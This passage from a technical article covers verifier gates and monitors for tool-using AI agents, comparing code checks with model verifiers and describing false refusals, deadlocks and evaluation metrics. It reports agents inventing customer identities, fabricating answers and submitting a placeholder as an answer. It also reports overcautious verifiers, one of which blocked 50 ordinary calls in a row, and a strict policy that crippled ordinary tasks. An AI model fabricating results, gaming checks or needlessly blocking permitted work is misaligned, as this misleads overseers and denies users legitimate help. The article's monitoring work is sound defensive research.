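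The kind of judge and the facts it is given mainly affect how often it wrongly refuses. Reddy and colleagues found gains with gates that were code reading the current database. Im's verifier was a small model reading a shortened transcript, and it rejected good calls because the harness had cut facts it needed.

The rules limit which ruinous calls the gate can stop. Sah and colleagues' verifier had instructions to approve the lookups in which agents invented identities. In a sample of 101 incorrect airline calls, *Think Before You Act* found 42 that failed none of JevAct's questions, because the questions covered the policy and not what the customer had asked for. Even a perfect verifier using those questions would have missed these calls. JevAct's telecoms check did well because it addressed a mistake that agents often made.

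How much a gate helps depends on the agent's ability and the task. A very weak agent rarely turns a rejection into a correct result, while a strong one produces few drafts that the gate rejects. JevAct returned 0.39 airline drafts per run to GPT-4.1 and 0.03 to Qwen3.8-27B. Blocking the call mostly achieves the right outcome when that outcome is to refuse a cancellation, but when the customer is entitled to a different change, the agent still has to find it.

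### Code, a model verifier or both?

Code is the better choice when a check can be settled from a record, such as whether an identifier appeared earlier in the conversation, and it takes almost no compute to run. In the pilot reported in *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), code made eight of the nine successful corrections. A model verifier rejected all five plans it reviewed on the grounds that they didn't guarantee what later searches would find, which no plan could do. The pilot used only five questions, so it doesn't show how common this problem is.

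A model verifier is useful when a check depends on what somebody meant, and it works best with a narrow question and all the relevant text. Kaynar and colleagues first had a model decide whether whole answers were fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. They then had code first check whether the figures in an answer appeared in the tool results and recalculate totals. The model judged only the remaining cases, and only on whether the agent had answered a different question from the one asked. With these checks and a second model supervising each step, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and fabricated ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

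Many actions, such as cancellations, need both a code check and a model verifier, either of which can block the call. Running the code first avoids running the model on calls that the code blocks. When a model verifier keeps catching the same simple mistake, developers can move that check into code. Afoud and Wu did this in three lines of code after their verifier caught an agent submitting a placeholder as its answer.

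The time and money a model verifier takes depend heavily on how often it runs and how much it writes. JevAct checks only some actions and Kev writes nothing, so with GPT-4.1 on airline tasks the agent and verifier together read about 18% more tokens than the agent alone. The verifier cost an estimated $0.0017 per task, compared with $0.0231 when GPT-4.1 answered the same questions. The in-car harness, by contrast, took six times as long per turn. PolicyGuard delays every change to data by at least one model call, which matters more on the phone than in an email.

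### False refusals, deadlocks and gaps

Strict rules can make a system look safe by stopping its ordinary work. Sankar and colleagues also tested a read-only policy against attacks in seven simulated settings. The policy cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it cut success on ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, a loss like the one NOMOS caused in Slack. In the telecoms setting, where ordinary tasks rarely required changing anything, success on those tasks stayed at about 75%.

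A mistaken model verifier can stop an agent from making any progress. In one of *MENTOR*'s comparisons, a verifier called DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups, because it wrongly classified each one as needing the user's confirmation. Its input included the calls that had run but not the ones it had blocked, so nothing in that input showed that the agent was stuck.

Rules can also block each other, like the pair that NOMOS loaded without reporting a problem. *MENTOR* turns the rules into a map of possible sessions and marks the calls after which the task can't be finished without breaking a rule. If two rules blocked each other, the map would show no permitted way to finish the task from the start. Developers without such a map can check each rule by finding the call that would satisfy it and testing whether the other rules allow that call.

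No set of rules covers every error, and a check can catch errors only in the answers and actions that pass through it. A low number of rejections can therefore mean either that the agent behaves well or that the checks miss most of its errors.

### What to log and measure

For every check, the log should record the proposed call and its arguments, the facts the gate used and their sources, the rule, the verdict, and the attempt number. For a model verifier, it should also record the probability and the exact text the verifier received. Im could find the missing order status only because the traces showed what the gate had decided and why. Crashes and timeouts need their own category, since counting them as approvals or rejections would hide a broken gate.

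The basic measures are:

- **Firing rate:** the share of checked calls that the gate rejects. A sudden change may mean that a tool's output has changed, and a rate of zero may mean that the gate isn't working.
- **Precision:** the share of rejections that are correct.
- **Recall:** the share of calls deserving rejection that the gate rejects.
- **Recovery:** the share of runs with a rejection that still end in the right result without a violation.
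- **Compliant success:** the share of all runs that end that way.

JevAct replayed 260 labelled airline calls, 101 of them incorrect, through Kev's questions. Kev flagged 32 incorrect calls and two correct ones. It therefore flagged 13% of the calls, with 94% precision and 32% recall.

As with the age classifier, precision falls when true cases are rare. If only 1% of 10,000 calls were incorrect and Kev's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 32 of the 100 incorrect calls and about 125 of the 9,900 correct ones, so its precision would be about 20%. The false-alarm rate is based on just two cases and could easily be higher or lower. Even so, a company can't assume that precision measured on a test full of violations will hold for its own traffic.

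Recall is harder to measure, because the misses are among the calls the gate allowed. Somebody has to review a sample of those calls, with extra cases involving refunds, cancellations and other actions that could do serious harm. The reviewers also need precise criteria. Im's two annotators agreed on policy compliance in only 65% of cases at first, and in 74% after discussing the criteria.

Measuring the gate's effect on compliant success requires running the same agent with and without the gate, in a test environment where mistakes do no harm. A third version that sends some calls back at random shows whether the gate's verdicts help or the agent merely benefits from another try. The test needs permitted requests as well as forbidden ones, because a gate that rejected every cancellation would score perfectly on the forbidden ones.
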